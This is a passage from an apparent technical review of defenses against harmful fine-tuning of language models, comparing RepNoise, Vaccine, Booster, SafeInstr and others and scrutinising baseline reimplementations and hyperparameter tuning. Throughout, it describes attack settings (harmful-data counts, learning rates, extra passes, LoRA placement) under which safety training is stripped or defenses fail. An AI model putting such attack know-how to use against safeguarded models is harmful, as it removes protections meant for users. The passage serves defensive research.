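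| Training of RepNoise | 1 pass, 10,000 pairs | 20 passes, 5,000 safe and 5,000 harmful answers | partly |
| Safe and harmful answers | to the same questions | possibly to different questions | no |
| Vaccine's ρ | 1 and 10 | 5 | yes, little effect |
| Code for the rival method | Vaccine code from a third person | the Booster team's version of RepNoise | no |
| Attack data | 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples | 100 harmful examples and 900 from SST2 | partly |
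| Passes in the attack | 1 | 20 | partly |
| Learning rate of the attack | 3 to 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | no |
| Harmful examples used by both defense and attack | all | none, but from the same source | yes, little effect |
| Prompt format | question and answer | instruction, input and response | no |
| Score | mean classifier score | percentage marked unsafe | the cut-off yes, the classifier partly |

**The starting model** is the best-supported explanation. In an appendix, Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to the plain Llama2-7B, the model that the Booster team later used. Before the attack it worked well, taking the score from 0.58 to 0.08. The protection didn't last:

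| Attack | Chat model, no defense | Chat model, RepNoise | Plain model, no defense | Plain model, RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The same team did these runs with the same type of attack and the same classifier, but RepNoise went from near-complete protection on the chat model to almost none on the plain one. The Booster team also found almost no protection. According to RepNoise's designers, this is because the method preserves safety training that a model already has. However, they searched for new settings when they moved to other chat models and don't report doing so for the plain one, so some of the loss could come from settings that suited only the chat model.

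Vaccine seems to depend less on the starting model. In Huang and colleagues' original tests, it beat SFT by 10.0 points on Llama2-7B and by 6.4 points on Vicuna-7B, a model already fine-tuned on conversations.

**The way of scoring** can't account for the reversal by itself. Suppose a classifier gives each answer a score between 0 and 1 and marks it unsafe at 0.5 or above. If the mean score is m, the share s of unsafe answers must satisfy

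2m − 1 ≤ s ≤ 2m.

Each unsafe answer adds at least 0.5 to the total and each safe answer adds at most 0.5, which give the upper and lower limits, respectively, on the share of unsafe answers. RepNoise's mean never exceeds 0.13, so at most 26% of its answers would count as unsafe. Vaccine's mean is at least 0.70 under the five stronger attacks, so at least 40% of its answers would count as unsafe. Converting the RepNoise team's means into percentages would therefore leave RepNoise ahead under all five attacks.

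A different classifier could still matter. Rosati's team trained their own on BeaverTails and checked it against GPT-4o mini, which rated answers from 1 to 5. GPT-4o mini gave the attacked chat model 4.27 and RepNoise 1.81 after the same attack, so the gap isn't peculiar to their classifier. But some of RepNoise's scores were low because its answers had become disfluent. In a wider sweep of learning rates, this led to scores of 0.00 at 4 × 10⁻⁵ and 7 × 10⁻⁵, which lie between the rates in the main table. That probably didn't happen in the Booster runs, where RepNoise still classified 93% of the SST2 sentences correctly.

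The choice of ρ for Vaccine also explains little. Rosati and colleagues ran both ρ = 1 and ρ = 10, and the results agreed to within 0.05 under every attack. Using only ρ = 1 looks unfair, since that value did almost nothing in the Vaccine team's own test, but Rosati and colleagues did so only in their separate test on toxic text.

**Shared examples** may have given RepNoise an advantage, because its designers trained it on the same examples that the attacker later used, which they call the best case for a defender. Vaccine can't benefit this way, since it never sees harmful answers. When RepNoise's designers split the data in half, so that the attacker had 5,000 examples RepNoise had not seen, RepNoise still scored between 0.08 and 0.12. The source of the data matters more than the particular examples. An attack with a different set of harmful questions, HEx-PHI, raised the score of a RepNoise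 model trained on BeaverTails to 0.74. The Booster team drew the harmful data for both the defense and the attack from the same source, so this weakness can't explain their result.

The attacks are harder to compare. Rosati's team attacked RepNoise with up to 10,000 different harmful examples, using each once, while the Booster attack repeats 100 harmful examples 20 times, mixed with harmless sentences about films. Repetition hurts RepNoise, which fails after a second pass over 10,000 examples at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵. Harmless data seems to hurt less. When Rosati's team fine-tuned the model on one of five harmless writing tasks and then attacked it with 1,000 harmful examples, RepNoise scored 0.08 or less after four of the tasks and 0.27 after the other. However, that test used the two kinds of data one after the other, whereas the Booster attack mixes them.

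Each team picked an attack that breaks its own undefended model. Rosati's team first tried 100 harmful examples, using an earlier paper's settings, but the harmfulness score of Meta's undefended chat model barely changed, from 0.04 to 0.06. With 100 harmful examples among 1,000, the score of the Booster team's undefended model rose from 1.3% to 33.7%. Meta's safety training evidently withstands harmful fine-tuning much better than the Booster team's, which used 5,000 safe answers and a LoRA adaptor, though the number of updates also differed.

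**The training of RepNoise** is the other strong candidate. Rosati and colleagues trained for one pass through the data for their main results. With two passes, the score under the strongest attack rose from 0.12 to 0.78, which is no protection. Doubling the learning rate instead raised it to 0.74, and the defense failed against that attack with two of the three random seeds they tried. The Booster team trained every alignment-stage method for 20 passes. The amount of data is less of a concern, because with 5,000 pairs RepNoise still scored 0.11 or less under five of the six attacks.

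LoRA makes it impossible to say how much harm the 20 passes did, because training small added matrices for 20 passes may change a model less than training all its weights for two. LoRA could also weaken RepNoise directly. Vaccine's adaptors sit only on the attention modules. If Booster put its adaptors in the same place, RepNoise could only reach its target indirectly, because it pushes the outputs of the MLP, a different part of each layer, towards noise. RepNoise needs deep changes to work, since it gave no protection when the earliest layers were frozen. This mechanism is plausible, but no published run compares RepNoise with and without LoRA on the same model.

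### How faithful were the rewrites?

This shows that a correct version of RepNoise could well have scored 32.1 in the Booster team's setting, so the low score is poor evidence of a mistake. The team may still have implemented RepNoise incorrectly.

The code is worth a closer look. Huang and colleagues describe RepNoise as a method that pushes harmful representations towards noise with an MMD term, and they don't mention the ascent term, the mask or the logarithm. The omissions may mean nothing, since this is a short summary of a rival's method. Their timings suggest that the program does more than add one term. Alignment takes 2.69 hours with RepNoise, compared with 0.54 with SFT and 1.86 with Booster, which runs the model three times per update. Computing a loss at every layer would explain the extra time.

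The Booster team may also have broken up the pairs that RepNoise uses. It took the paired data that Rosati's team had built, but sampled 5,000 items for the safe answers and "another 5000 instances" for the harmful ones. If the team drew the two sets separately, most batches would pair a safe answer to one question with a harmful answer to another, and the mask would have little to match. Rosati's team found that RepNoise was much more fragile without pairs.

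Rosati and colleagues' version of Vaccine raises similar doubts. They thank Ben Rank for the implementation, so they didn't use the Georgia Tech group's program directly. They also describe Vaccine as adding a loss that keeps representations close to the original ones, and group it with defenses that need control over fine-tuning. Vaccine has no such loss and doesn't change the fine-tuning stage. This loose description in the literature review doesn't mean Rank's code is wrong, but the paper gives no learning rate, number of passes or adaptor setup for Vaccine that readers could check.

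The adaptor setup can make a real difference. Huang and colleagues compared their usual Double-LoRA setup with a single adaptor for both stages:

| Task | Vaccine's lead over SFT, two adaptors | Vaccine's lead over SFT, one adaptor |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| AGNEWS (news topics) | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| GSM8K | 8.2 | 2.2 |

Someone who used one adaptor would find less than half of Vaccine's advantage on two of the three tasks. This mistake would be easy to make because one passage in the paper's appendix states that all methods use "the same LoRA adaptor for alignment/fine-tuning", while another assigns two adaptors to SFT and Vaccine and one to EWC. The first passage may mean only that the adaptors had the same shape.

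Two extra runs would show whether the code or the setting caused the reversal. One would run the Booster team's version of RepNoise in the original experiment, on the chat model with all weights trained, and the other would run the original RepNoise code in the Booster experiment. If the Booster team's version scored near 0.12 in the original experiment, their code would be sound and the setting would have to explain the reversal. If it scored near 0.7 there while the original code did well, their code would be at fault. A similar pair of runs would test Rank's version of Vaccine. Each run would need less than three hours of alignment.

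### Vaccine in later comparisons

There is more evidence on Vaccine, because later papers ran it more often. Its own group's results already show the limits. In the Lisa experiments, Huang and colleagues varied the amount of user data at p = 0.1:

| n | SFT | Vaccine | Vaccine's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44.7 | 34.6 | 10.1 |
| 2,000 | 51.0 | 47.1 | 3.9 |
| 3,000 | 51.4 | 48.5 | 2.9 |
| 4,000 | 52.0 | 51.3 | 0.7 |
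| 5,000 | 51.6 | 52.7 | −1.1 |

Vaccine's own team, using its own code, found that the defense lost its whole advantage when the attacker had five times as much data, so an outside report that Vaccine fails under a heavy attack would agree with the team's result. The advantage also disappeared under Antidote's settings. Vaccine can also reduce accuracy on the user's task. With Mistral-7B as the base model, it lowered the harmful score on GSM8K from 46.9 to 41.1, but accuracy fell from 24.3% to 8.9%.

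*Antibody*, from a team at Monash University, tests Vaccine under a lighter attack, with n = 1,000, and leaves RepNoise out of its main comparisons. At p = 0.2 on SST2, it reports 44.16 for Vaccine and 36.29 for SFT, so the defended model is less safe than the undefended one. Vaccine also does worse than SFT by 5 points on AGNEWS and by 16 on AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval result comes from a single run, while the others are averages over three seeds.

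This looks like a plain failure to reproduce Vaccine. The GSM8K results, for which both papers tested the same four harmful ratios on Llama2-7B, suggest something else:

| p | SFT, Booster paper | SFT, *Antibody* | Vaccine, Booster paper | Vaccine, *Antibody* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14.8 | 10.68 | 4.5 | 7.15 |
| 0.1 | 23.2 | 15.59 | 10.5 | 13.07 |
| 0.15 | 32.4 | 19.06 | 18.4 | 19.55 |
| 0.2 | 40.0 | 23.94 | 24.6 | 23.60 |

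Vaccine's scores agree to within 3 points at every ratio, while the undefended SFT model's scores differ by 4 points at the lowest ratio and by 16 at the highest. Vaccine lost its lead because the SFT model got safer.

The Monash team used batches of 16 where the Booster team used 10, so their attack makes about 1,260 updates to the model instead of 2,000. They also scored answers to 699 prompts from a different BeaverTails set. Fewer updates probably explain part of the change, since their SFT model also learned less mathematics (11.4% correct at p = 0.1, against 16.1%). But fewer updates and different prompts should have lowered Vaccine's scores too, so the two teams' SFT models may already have differed after alignment. The contrast is larger on Qwen2-7B, where SFT scores 37.9 in the Booster experiment at p = 0.1 but 14.54 in *Antibody* at p = 0.2, with twice the share of harmful data.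 Vaccine beats SFT by almost 28 points in the Booster experiment and loses to it by nearly 4 in *Antibody*.

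## What do papers run when they say they compared with SafeInstr?

Vaccine and RepNoise each have their own training algorithm, so a reimplementation can be unfaithful. SafeInstr only adds harmful instructions paired with safe answers to the fine-tuning data, then trains as usual. There is no special algorithm to get wrong, but researchers still have to choose how many examples to add and which ones. In the comparisons below, the added examples amount to between 0.02% and 28% of the rest of the training data.

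### The original study

Bianchi and colleagues wanted to find out whether a model could learn to refuse dangerous requests while it was learning to follow instructions in general. They weren't defending the model against an attacker. They took 2,000 questions from Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which paid workers tried to get harmful answers out of a language model. They used GPT-3.5 to turn each question into an instruction and to write a safe response, usually a refusal. For example, "How do I break into a house?" became "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house".

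The team added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 of these pairs to 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, and trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on the mixtures with LoRA. Without any safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed, but at 2,000 examples the model was needlessly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless test questions.

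None of these models had safety training to lose, and Alpaca contains no deliberately harmful examples. Anyone who runs SafeInstr against harmful fine-tuning is therefore using it in a setting that the original paper never tested.

The study also doesn't establish how many safety examples to add to datasets of other sizes. The team always used 20,000 ordinary instructions, so 500 safety examples always equaled 2.5%, and a later user can't tell from the results whether to copy the number or the percentage. The abstract recommends 3%, which would be 600 examples, but the nearest amounts the team tested were 500 and 1,000.

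### Ten examples

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, cite the 3% but use a different rule for their SafeInstr baseline. They set the number of safety examples at 10% of PureBad, a set of 100 harmful examples, "in all experiments", so the baseline gets ten safety examples regardless of what else is in the training data. Their own defense is applied after fine-tuning. It treats the difference between a chat model's weights and its base model's weights as the direction of safety, and projects the LoRA changes onto that direction in the layers where they differ most from it.

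Ten safety examples are plenty for PureBad alone, which has 100 records. The second dataset mixes PureBad with 1,000 dialogues to summarise, and ten examples are 0.9% of those 1,100 records. The third is the full Alpaca dataset, which has 50,098 records and no harmful examples, and ten examples are 0.02% of it. Using 3% would have meant 33 examples for the mixed dataset and about 1,500 for Alpaca.

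These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 (safest) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Dose of SafeInstr | No defense | SafeInstr | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 10% | 4.66 | 1.064 | 1.055 |
| 1,000 dialogues and 100 harmful examples | 0.9% | 2.63 | 1.32 | 1.297 |
| 50,098 Alpaca records | 0.02% | 2.25 | 2.04 | 1.09 |

With ten examples, SafeInstr does surprisingly well against the harmful data. Hsu and colleagues write that Safe LoRA's score on the dialogues is at least 0.1 lower than those of both baselines, but in their table the gap to SafeInstr is 0.023. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SafeInstr does slightly better on the dialogues, scoring 1.236 against Safe LoRA's 1.268. It fails on Gemma, where it lowers the score only from 3.803 to 3.389, while Safe LoRA reaches 2.209.

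Safe LoRA's large advantage over SafeInstr on Llama-2 is on Alpaca. Hsu and colleagues attribute SafeInstr's poor result to the size of the dataset, and they call its need for enough safety examples a drawback of the method. The explanation is plausible, because with batches of five and five passes over the data, the model makes about 50,000 updates, and at most 50 of them include a safety example. On PureBad, up to 50 of only 110 updates do. But Hsu and colleagues chose to use ten safety examples, and the data that the original study released would have covered a 3% dose. The 2.04 shows that ten examples are too few for Alpaca, but it is hardly evidence about SafeInstr at the dose its designers recommend.

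The second safety measure in these experiments may make SafeInstr look safer than it is. It counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". GPT-3.5's refusals in the safety data are full of such phrases. SafeInstr's attack success rate on PureBad is 1.21%, lower than the original chat model's 3.03%, although GPT-4 rates the two models' answers as almost equally safe.

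### A dose that depends on the attack

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, use a similar rule. Their defense, GuardSpace, freezes the parts of the weights that matter most for the model's behavior on harmful prompts, and restricts training so that its responses to such prompts change as little as possible. They set the number of safety examples for SafeInstr at 10% of the harmful examples in the user's data:

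d = 0.1 × p × n.

With n = 1,000 and p = 0.1, d is again ten, or 1% of the dataset. The share is always 0.1p, so it reaches 3% only when 30% of the user's data is harmful.

No provider could follow this rule, because it requires knowing p. A provider who could count the harmful examples could probably just delete them. The rule also gives odd results at the edges, as the harmful scores for Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K show:

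| p | Safety examples under the rule | No defense | SafeInstr | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.8 | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 40.8 | 13.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 56.0 | 17.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.15 | 15 | 34.0 | 37.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 2.4 |

At p = 0, SafeInstr adds no examples, so its results should match those with no defense. But its harmful score is 3.6 points lower, and its accuracy is 20.5%, compared with 24.6% for no defense. Either the team used a different number of examples for this cell, or two runs of the same training differed by this much.

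The SafeInstr row may also have been produced differently from the others. Every other method's accuracies in this experiment are multiples of 0.2, which fits a test of 500 questions, but four of SafeInstr's five are not (20.5, 19.3, 22.1 and 20.5 again). Zhang and colleagues may have used a different test set for SafeInstr, averaged several runs or taken the numbers from elsewhere.

SafeInstr's reduction of the harmful score from 56.0 to 17.6 is impressive for ten examples. On Gemma-2-9B, it ties with GuardSpace at 2.8 and solves more of the math problems (76.2% versus 70.2%). GuardSpace uses far more safety data, although it needs only prompts, not answers. It takes 520 harmful prompts to find the safety-relevant weights and another 520 to build the restriction on training. With only 120 prompts in the second set, GuardSpace's harmful score rose to 24.8, worse than SafeInstr's with ten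 examples. It would be useful to know how SafeInstr performs with 520 examples.

### The whole file

*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) tested the baseline, which it calls SafeInstruct, much more fairly. It tried SafeInstruct with 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 examples and compared its method with the safest version, which was always the one with the most examples. Bianchi's team released a file of 2,483 pairs, so "2,500" must mean the whole file.

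SafeMERGE repairs a model after fine-tuning by blending its least safe layers with those of a safety-trained copy. The copy learns from the same file, so the comparison is mostly about how to use the data. The user data contains only mathematics problems (GSM8K) or biomedical questions (PubMedQA), with no harmful examples, which means that these results don't show how SafeInstr handles an attack. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers on DirectHarm, a set of harmful prompts:

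| Model and task | No defense | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 27.8 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 7.9 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama-2, PubMedQA | 12.5 | 26.0 | 18.8 | 15.2 | 12.2 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1, GSM8K | 28.3 | 17.8 | 14.4 | 13.7 | 12.5 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1, PubMedQA | 23.5 | 18.9 | 15.1 | 12.5 | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| Qwen-2, GSM8K | 25.3 | 19.5 | 17.5 | 15.7 | 13.7 | 8.2 |
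| Qwen-2, PubMedQA | 26.0 | 15.5 | 14.2 | 13.5 | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| Qwen-2.5, GSM8K | 22.1 | 17.4 | 15.5 | 13.3 | 12.5 | 10.1 |
| Qwen-2.5, PubMedQA | 20.2 | 16.1 | 14.9 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 11.1 |

The choice of dose makes a large difference to how good SafeMERGE looks. Its average lead over SafeInstr is 3 points with all 2,500 examples, but it would have been almost 9 if the team had stopped at 100. Both numbers would have appeared under the same baseline's name. (Whether new methods usually get more tuning than their baselines is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

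These runs also help with the question the original study left open, because 2,500 examples are 28% of GSM8K but only 1.2% of PubMedQA. Even 100 examples, about 0.05% of the data on PubMedQA, lower the score there for three of the four models, and for Qwen-2 they help more than on GSM8K. So SafeInstr may have failed on Alpaca partly because ten examples are very few, and not only because they are a tiny share of the data.

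Llama-2 on PubMedQA is the exception, scoring worse with 100, 500 or 1,000 safety examples than with none. There is no obvious reason why 100 mostly cautious answers would double the share of unsafe ones. The undefended score of 12.5 may be low by chance, since Djuhera and colleagues sampled the test answers with a fair amount of randomness. A paper that tested only Llama-2 on this task with 100 safety examples would have reported that SafeInstr makes models less safe.

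### Does it matter which examples?

Someone who adds only ten of the 2,483 pairs has to choose which ones, and the file is more mixed than its name suggests. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to sort the pairs by whether the instruction is harmful and whether the response refuses. Many pairs are refusals of harmful instructions, but others answer a sensitive request safely, refuse a harmless one, or simply help. For example, one instruction asks for a demonstration of how to cook something, and the response is "Of course! What would you like to cook?"

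The team then repeated the original experiment with Llama 2 7B and 20,000 Alpaca instructions, choosing the safety examples in several ways. The table compares randomly chosen examples with examples that are all refusals of harmful instructions, spread evenly over categories of harm. Scores on 700 BeaverTails prompts run from 0 (harmless) to 4, and the model scores 2.37 with no safety examples.

| Safety examples | Share of 20,000 | Random picks | Refusals from every category |
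|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25% | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.84 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 0.75% | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 1.25% | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 2.5% | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Careful selection helps most at around 100 to 150 examples. By 500, the difference it makes is smaller than the spread between repeated draws. The number of examples matters much more. Linear interpolation between the random results suggests that 150 carefully selected examples score about as well as 205 random ones. Selection is therefore worth roughly 55 extra examples, which anyone with the file already has. Careful selection is easier to justify where more safety data would make the model refuse too much, an effect Pham and colleagues also observed as the number of examples grew.

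Random picks also vary. At 150 examples, the success rate of a separate set of attacks is 27.4%, plus or minus a reported 3.7 points. The study didn't test as few as ten examples, where one or two cooking questions would be a noticeable part of the safety data. Neither Hsu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues state how they picked their examples.

The starting model matters too. With 100 random examples, the plain Llama 3 model scores 1.80 and its instruction-tuned version, which already has safety training, scores 0.83. This may partly explain why ten examples work so well in the Safe LoRA and GuardSpace experiments, which start from chat models. The examples only have to preserve refusals the model has already learned.

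### Is VLGuard the same recipe?

The Lisa paper has no SafeInstr baseline, but it includes VLGuard, which comes from research on models that process images. Huang and colleagues note that SafeInstr "follows a similar insight", and the two procedures are the same, since both mix safety examples into the user's data.

The ingredients differ. In the Lisa experiments, the safe answers come from BeaverTails, and the model has already trained on answers from that dataset in the alignment stage. With SST2 as the user task and n = 5,000, the results were much weaker than SafeInstr's in the GuardSpace experiments:

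| p | SFT | VLGuard | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.6 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| 0.05 | 49.1 | 42.0 | 36.6 |
| 0.1 | 51.6 | 43.9 | 40.2 |
| 0.2 | 52.5 | 47.4 | 42.6 |
| 0.3 | 53.6 | 49.3 | 43.6 |

At p = 0.1, the harmful examples raise the SFT score by 17 points, and VLGuard reverses 7.7 of those points, a little under half. In the GuardSpace experiments on GSM8K, SafeInstr with ten examples reverses about four fifths of the rise.

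This doesn't make VLGuard the worse method, because the alignment data in the Lisa experiments limits how far any mixture could lower the harmful score. When Huang and colleagues used only that data in the fine-tuning stage, the score was still 34.0.

BeaverTails answers may also be a weak choice. Pham and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write refusals to about 3,000 harmful BeaverTails prompts and compared them with random pairs that the dataset labels safe. The refusals protected the model better at every dose. The VLGuard row is therefore a fair test of SafeInstr with one particular choice of data. It isn't a separate kind of defense, and its scores may not match those of SafeInstr elsewhere.

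### What a paper has to state

For a reader to know which SafeInstr a team ran, its paper has to give six things.

- The source of the examples. "Safety data" is too vague, since some well-known safety datasets contain few real refusals. Bianchi and colleagues looked at a chat model whose training data included one of these, and found that it often answered a malicious request by saying that it didn't understand the question.
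- The number of examples, as a plain count that doesn't depend on how many harmful examples the attacker adds.
- Their share of the training data. Giving both figures also exposes slips. The abstract of Pham and colleagues advertises a 41% reduction in harm from 0.05% more data, but the result that matches the 41% used 100 examples on top of 20,000, which is 0.5%.
- The method of selection, with the seed if the team drew the examples at random.
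- The number of times the model sees each example. The original study made up to four passes over the data, the GuardSpace experiments ten, and the SafeMERGE experiments six for GSM8K and two for PubMedQA. Ten examples and ten passes give 100 exposures, while the full file and six passes give about 15,000.
- The prompt template. Bianchi and colleagues found that safety examples phrased as questions protected a model less well against malicious instructions, so wording alone can change the result. In the Safe LoRA experiments, the harmful examples carry a system prompt that tells the model always to execute users' instructions, and the dialogues carry one about summarising. The paper prints both formats but not the format of the ten safety examples. If these had a template of their own, the model could have learned to refuse in one format and comply in another.

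A paper can report all of this in one appendix sentence, such as "We randomly drew 300 of the 2,483 pairs released by Bianchi and colleagues (seed 1), added them to 10,000 user examples (3%), and trained on the mixture for 20 epochs with the user data's prompt template."

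## Does the new method get more tuning than its baselines?

The dose of SafeInstr is a hyperparameter, a number that researchers choose before training starts. Every defense has at least one, and the value chosen can greatly affect the defense's harmful score. Researchers know their own method best and have more reason to keep adjusting it, so they often try more settings for it than for the baselines before reporting a result. Djuhera and colleagues tuned a rival method more than is usual, trying four doses of SafeInstr and reporting the safest.

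### What extra trials do to a score

A team that tries more settings will usually find better ones. A baseline run at its published defaults uses settings chosen for another model, dataset and learning rate. If it scores badly, the baseline may be weak or the settings may not fit.

Extra trials also help when the settings are all equally good. Suppose a defense has k settings, each with a true harmful score of 30, and chance moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 3 points. If F(x) is the probability that a single run scores x or lower, the best of k independent runs scores x or lower with probability

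1 − (1 − F(x))ᵏ,

which grows with k. With normally distributed errors, the expected best score falls like this:

| Settings tried | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best HS | 30.0 | 28.3 | 26.9 | 26.5 | 25.7 | 24.4 |

A team that tries eight settings of its own method and one setting of an equally good rival will report an average lead of 4.3 points. Its method will come out ahead eight times out of nine, because each of the nine runs is equally likely to have the lowest score.

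The team can remove this bias by training again at the chosen setting with a new seed and reporting the second score, which will average 30. Scoring the same model on new prompts removes only the effect of lucky prompts, so the score can still be inflated by a lucky training run. A provider can't rely on that luck, because it has to fine-tune again for every customer.

### Booster's two parameters

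Booster is a good case to study because its designers published so many of their trials. With f for the loss on safe answers and h for the loss on harmful ones, Huang and colleagues look for weights w that solve

min_w f(w) + λ [ h(w) − h(w − α ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖) ].

The term in brackets is how much one training step of length α on harmful data would reduce the harmful loss. λ is the weight on keeping this reduction small, relative to learning the safe answers.

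The defaults are λ = 5 and α = 0.1. The team varied each parameter while holding the other at its default, using SST2:

| λ (α = 0.1) | HS | FA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.0 | 92.66 |
| 0.1 | 25.6 | 93.35 |
| 1 | 26.0 | 91.40 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 93.23 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 93.58 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 93.46 |
| 50 | 23.4 | 93.58 |
| 100 | 77.2 | 93.58 |

| α (λ = 5) | HS | FA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8 | 93.35 |
| 0.01 | 4.7 | 92.78 |
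| 0.1 | 8.3 | 93.23 |
| 0.5 | 72.4 | 92.66 |
| 1 | 78.0 | 89.11 |
| 5 | 75.3 | 91.97 |

At λ = 1, Booster would have ranked behind Lisa, which scores 23.7. At a step size of α = 0.5, its harmful score is more than double the undefended model's 33.7, though accuracy drops by only half a point. Huang and colleagues suspect that training becomes unstable, or that a step that long no longer resembles a real attack. A more specific cause may be the +λh(w) term in Booster's objective, which on its own would train the model to give harmful answers. The second harmful term normally cancels most of this effect, but after a long step the two terms' gradients may no longer match, and Booster would then train the model to give the answers it is meant to prevent.

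Good values would be hard to guess without trying them. For small α, the bracketed term is approximately α‖∇h(w)‖, so λ and α should matter mainly through their product. The setting λ = 5 and α = 0.01 has a product of 0.05, between the products for λ = 0.1 and λ = 1 in the first table. Those two settings score about 26, but this one scores 4.7. Either the approximation already fails at α = 0.1, or some of these scores depend heavily on chance.

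There is some direct evidence of luck. Setting either parameter to zero reduces Booster to plain SFT, so the 27.0, the 31.8 and the SFT baseline's 33.7 should all measure the same thing. Their standard deviation is about 3.5 points, so the 3 points in the example above were realistic.

In fairness, Huang and colleagues didn't report their best number. Three of the 13 distinct settings have a lower harmful score than the default, and two of these (λ = 10 and λ = 20) also have higher accuracy. They also used one setting for all four user tasks, reasoning that a provider aligns the model before knowing what customers will want. But they add that the best setting differs by task, so they must have tried several settings on other tasks too. They don't report how many.

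### What the rivals got

The Booster paper describes the tuning of each baseline in a sentence or less. The hours below cover only training, not generating and scoring answers.

| Method | Values tried | Value used | Hours per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | eight for λ, six for α | λ = 5, α = 0.1 | 1.95 |
| Vaccine | ρ = 0.1, 1, 2, 5, 10 | ρ = 5 | 1.15 |
| Lisa | ρ = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 | ρ = 0.01 | 0.10, after a shared alignment run |
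| RepNoise | no search mentioned | α = 1, β = 0.001 | 2.78 |

(Each method has its own parameters, and the shared Greek letters mean nothing. Lisa's ρ is the strength of the penalty on drift.)

Searching over even one parameter for Vaccine and Lisa is more tuning than many papers do for their baselines. The same group designed both methods, so it knew which parameter to vary.

Huang and colleagues seem not to have tuned RepNoise, the only outside defense. They reused the two values that Rosati and colleagues had chosen for a very different training run, although the protection was sensitive to β even in that run. With some tuning, RepNoise could therefore score well below 32.1. Compute time may have been the obstacle, but the roughly 25 hours spent on Booster's 13 settings would have been enough to try nine settings of RepNoise.

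### Which prompts decided?

A careful team chooses settings on one set of harmful prompts and reports the score on another. The Booster, GuardSpace and Antibody papers don't mention a separate set for choosing settings.

Booster's default setting scores 8.3 and 93.23 in both sweeps and in the main results, so the team evidently scored the sweeps on the test prompts. This does little harm if they had already fixed the default, but more if they used these scores to choose it. The paper doesn't make clear which they did, and it doesn't identify the prompts used in the searches for Vaccine and Lisa.

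The other user tasks provide a rough check, because the published sweeps cover only SST2. These are the harmful scores on Llama2-7B with p = 0.1:

| User task | Lisa | Booster | Booster's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 23.7 | 8.3 | 15.4 |
| AGNEWS | 16.8 | 7.1 | 9.7 |
| GSM8K | 10.0 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| AlpacaEval | 14.3 | 36.7 | −22.4 |

Booster's lead is largest on SST2, the task used in the published sweeps. The lead shrinks on the other tasks, and Lisa is far ahead on AlpacaEval. This pattern would be expected if λ = 5 and α = 0.1 happened to suit SST2. Attack length could also contribute, because the AlpacaEval attack makes 100 passes over the data instead of 20, and Booster weakens under longer attacks. A small sweep on AlpacaEval would help distinguish these explanations.

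*Antibody* is a clearer case of tuning on the test task, though a fairly harmless one. Its defense trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful step, and a parameter sets the weight of this goal. The Monash team tried five weights on GSM8K. The best, 0.05, gave a harmful score of 1.24 and an accuracy of 15.07, and both numbers appear again in the main comparison. The next best harmful score was 1.72. With 699 prompts and three runs, the difference is about ten answers in 2,100, which could easily be luck. But picking the luckiest weight can't explain the defense's lead over the baselines, because even the worst nonzero weight scored 2.15, while the best baseline, Lisa, scored 5.86.

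The baselines are a bigger concern because *Antibody* describes how Vaccine, Booster and Lisa work but reports neither their parameter values nor any search for them. One of its experiments suggests that Booster had room to improve. When the team replaced Booster's constant λ with a rule that recalculates it at every update, the harmful score on AGNEWS fell from 15.88 to 8.97. A search for a better constant might have achieved part of this reduction.

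### Leaving rivals at their defaults

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, openly state that they kept the default settings for other methods. Their own defense repairs a LoRA adaptor after fine-tuning. Like Safe LoRA, it estimates the directions of safety from the difference between chat and base weights. It keeps the part of the adaptor that lies within those directions and shrinks the rest. A part with energy E (the sum of its squared entries) keeps the fraction

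1 / (1 + E / E_ref)

of its size, where E_ref is mostly the energy of the part that the method leaves alone.

The team fine-tuned two small chat models on 19,000 harmless examples and 1,000 harmful ones. In the table, attack success is the percentage of harmful requests the model doesn't refuse, and utility is a score for following detailed instructions. RESTA adds a "safety vector" to the fine-tuned weights, and SaLoRA adds a fixed safety module before fine-tuning.

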